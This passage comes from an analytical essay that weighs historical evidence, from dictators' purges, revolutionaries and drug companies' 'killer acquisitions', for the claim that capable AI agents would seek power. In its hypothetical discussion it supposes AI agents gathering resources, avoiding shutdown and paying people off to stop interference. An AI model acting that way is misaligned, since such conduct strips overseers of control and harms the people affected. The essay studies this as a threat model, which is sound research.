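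Some of the missing cases are leaders who gave up power they could have kept, such as George Washington, who won a revolutionary war and then resigned his command in 1783. Others are movements that never secured the army and lost. The essay mentions the Bolsheviks' rivals in 1917, who failed to organise a response, but it doesn't count them as revolutionaries who behaved differently.

Leaving out the losers can make a tactic look much more common than it is. Suppose 30 of the 100 movements seize the army, and 20 of those survive. Of the 70 that don't, only 5 survive. A historian who studies the 25 survivors will find that 80% of them seized the army, although only 30% of all the movements did. The historian would be right that seizing the army helps a movement survive, but wrong to infer that most revolutionaries do it.

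A defender of the essay could answer that the same filter might apply to AI systems. If companies run thousands of agents, and the few that gather resources become the most influential, it would matter little that most agents didn't seek power. That is a good reason to worry about power-seeking even if it is rare, but it doesn't support the claim that almost any capable agent would seek power.

Sudduth's dataset largely avoids the selection problem because it includes the 2,880 leader-years without a purge as well as the 320 with one. But including both kinds doesn't help if every case shares the feature in dispute.

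### Why more rulers would not settle the argument

The Jacobins, the Bolsheviks and the Iranian revolutionaries had very different beliefs, so no one ideology can explain what they had in common. But all of them were human, so the stronger form of the projection objection still applies. The incentive never appears in the historical record without the drive, a problem statisticians call confounding.

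Suppose psychologists could give each ruler a single score from 0 to 10 for fear and ambition. All real rulers score between 4 and 10, and the chance of a purge in a given year rises steadily from 10% at a score of 4 to 22% at a score of 10. Below 4, the chance might keep falling in a straight line to 2% at a score of 0, drop to zero immediately, or stay at 10%. The data fit all three possibilities because no ruler scores below 4.

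How much the history of purges should change someone's mind therefore depends on what they already believe about drives. Suppose Anna is 90% sure that an agent without human drives would never purge, while Ben puts the chance at only 10%. Both think that if purges don't require those drives, an agent without them would purge as often as a ruler in the same position. Both also believe at first that rulers with much to gain from purging do so in 5% of years, but a thorough history convinces them that the figure is 20%.

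| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that human drives are necessary | 90% | 10% |
| Chance that an unemotional agent purges in a year, before reading the history | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| The same chance after reading the history | 2% | 18% |
| The same chance after one test in which such an agent purges | 10.5% | 19.8% |

The history raises Ben's estimate by 13.5 percentage points and Anna's by only 1.5. Neither is being unreasonable. Rulers would purge in 20% of years whether or not drives are necessary, so the history gives Anna no reason to change her mind about drives. Ten more histories with the same result would not change either estimate.

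The last row supposes that researchers put one agent without human drives in a ruler's position, and it removes a rival. The row assumes this result had a 20% chance if drives aren't necessary, and a 2% chance if they are, because the test could seem to show a purge by mistake. The result is therefore ten times more likely if Ben is right, so Anna's belief that drives are necessary falls from 90% to about 47%. This one test changes her estimate much more than the whole history of dictatorship did, and brings it much closer to Ben's.

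### Agents with less emotion than a ruler

In its section on power-seeking, the essay offers the tumour as a precedent that involves no emotions. A tumour draws blood vessels towards itself and evades the immune system, which the essay compares to capturing resources and avoiding shutdown. Cancer cells behave this way because cells that did so outgrew the others, not because they plan. Under Hesse's causal requirement, a tumour is therefore poor evidence about an agent that seeks power because it has worked out that power is useful. It is a better analogy for a process that keeps whatever spreads, as some kinds of AI training might.

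Companies are a more useful comparison because they plan, and their decisions usually pass through budgets and committees. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, studied drug companies that buy a possible competitor's project to end it. Questcor sold Acthar, a hormone drug for infantile spasms and other rare conditions, and had a monopoly on that type of drug. In 2013 it bought the US rights to develop Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and then did not develop it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, accused Questcor of blocking a challenge to its monopoly.

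An example shows why a company might do this. Suppose an established drug will earn its owner 100. A start-up is developing a substitute that will cost 20 to finish, earn 60 and cut the older drug's earnings to 50. The project is therefore worth 40 to the start-up. If the established company bought the project and finished it, the two drugs together would earn 110, or 90 after the cost of development. The company earns more by dropping the new drug and keeping the 100. It would pay up to 50 to avoid the competition, and the start-up would accept anything above 40, so they could agree on 45.

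The incentive is weaker in a crowded market. If other companies had already cut the older drug's earnings to 30, and the new drug would take only another 10, the older drug's owner would pay at most 10 to get rid of the new one.

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether this happens using records on more than 16,000 drug projects begun by more than 4,000 companies, which let them follow each project before and after a sale. They called a purchase overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same kind of condition by the same biological mechanism. After the sale, overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely to continue development than acquired projects without overlap. Before the sale, the two groups had developed at much the same rate.

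Their estimate of how many purchases were meant to kill a project rests on a simple calculation. In a given year after a sale, 13.4% of overlapping projects showed some development, compared with 17.5% of the other purchased projects. Suppose that overlapping purchases are a mixture of killer acquisitions, which never lead to any development, and ordinary purchases, which develop at the usual 17.5%. If *n* is the killers' share of the mixture, then

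13.4% = (1 − *n*) × 17.5%,

which gives *n* = 23.4%. Overlapping projects made up 22.7% of all purchased projects, so killer acquisitions come to about 5.3% of the total, or 46 a year. If the ordinary purchases would instead have developed at 19.9%, the rate for projects that nobody bought, the share rises to 7.4%, or 63 a year.

*“Killer Acquisitions” in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, a review of the study from the consultancy Economists Incorporated, suggests another explanation, which is that a company already selling a similar drug may recognise sooner that a new one is going to fail. Economists Incorporated calls the evidence for killer acquisitions strongly suggestive but not definitive.

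That explanation fits the basic result but doesn't easily explain why the drop in development was concentrated in markets with few competitors and among buyers whose own patents had more than five years left. A company has less to protect when its patent is about to expire, but it doesn't become worse at spotting a failing drug.

The size of the deals is also suspicious. Companies must notify the FTC before making purchases above a certain threshold, and overlapping purchases bunched just below it, while others did not. Of the drugs in deals just under the threshold, 1.8% reached the market, compared with 9.1% of those in deals just over it. The researchers found no such gap around a lower value that had no legal significance. Like Sudduth's rulers, these companies seem to have acted most often when they had something to lose and were likely to get away with it.

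The study is evidence against the view that removing rivals requires fear or hatred. Executives may dislike a competitor, but few would resent an unfinished hormone drug. Anna should therefore be less confident if the drives she has in mind are anger and fear.

She can keep most of her confidence if she also has greed and ambition in mind. People run these companies, and many of them want bonuses, promotion and their colleagues' respect. The study compares companies that had more to gain with companies that had less, but people ran both, so it has a weaker version of the problem that affects the study of rulers.

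Many companies with a motive to bury a project seem to have gone on developing it. The researchers estimate that between two thirds and three quarters of overlapping purchases were not killer acquisitions, though they call their figures for killer acquisitions a lower bound.

Law also affects the method. A drug company that wants to stop a start-up can't send armed men to its laboratory, and if it buys the project, a court will make it pay. The start-up's founders leave with money, much as the Song generals are said to have done. An AI system trying to stop people from interfering might also prefer to pay them, but only while somebody could punish it for using force.

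The essay includes the British East India Company, which law restrained much less. It began as a trading firm, then acquired an army, collected taxes and came to rule large parts of India. Its directors had shareholders to satisfy and could order a conquest without hating anyone in Bengal. But they were still ambitious men, and the company is famous because it succeeded, so its example has the same two weaknesses as evidence as those of the revolutionaries.
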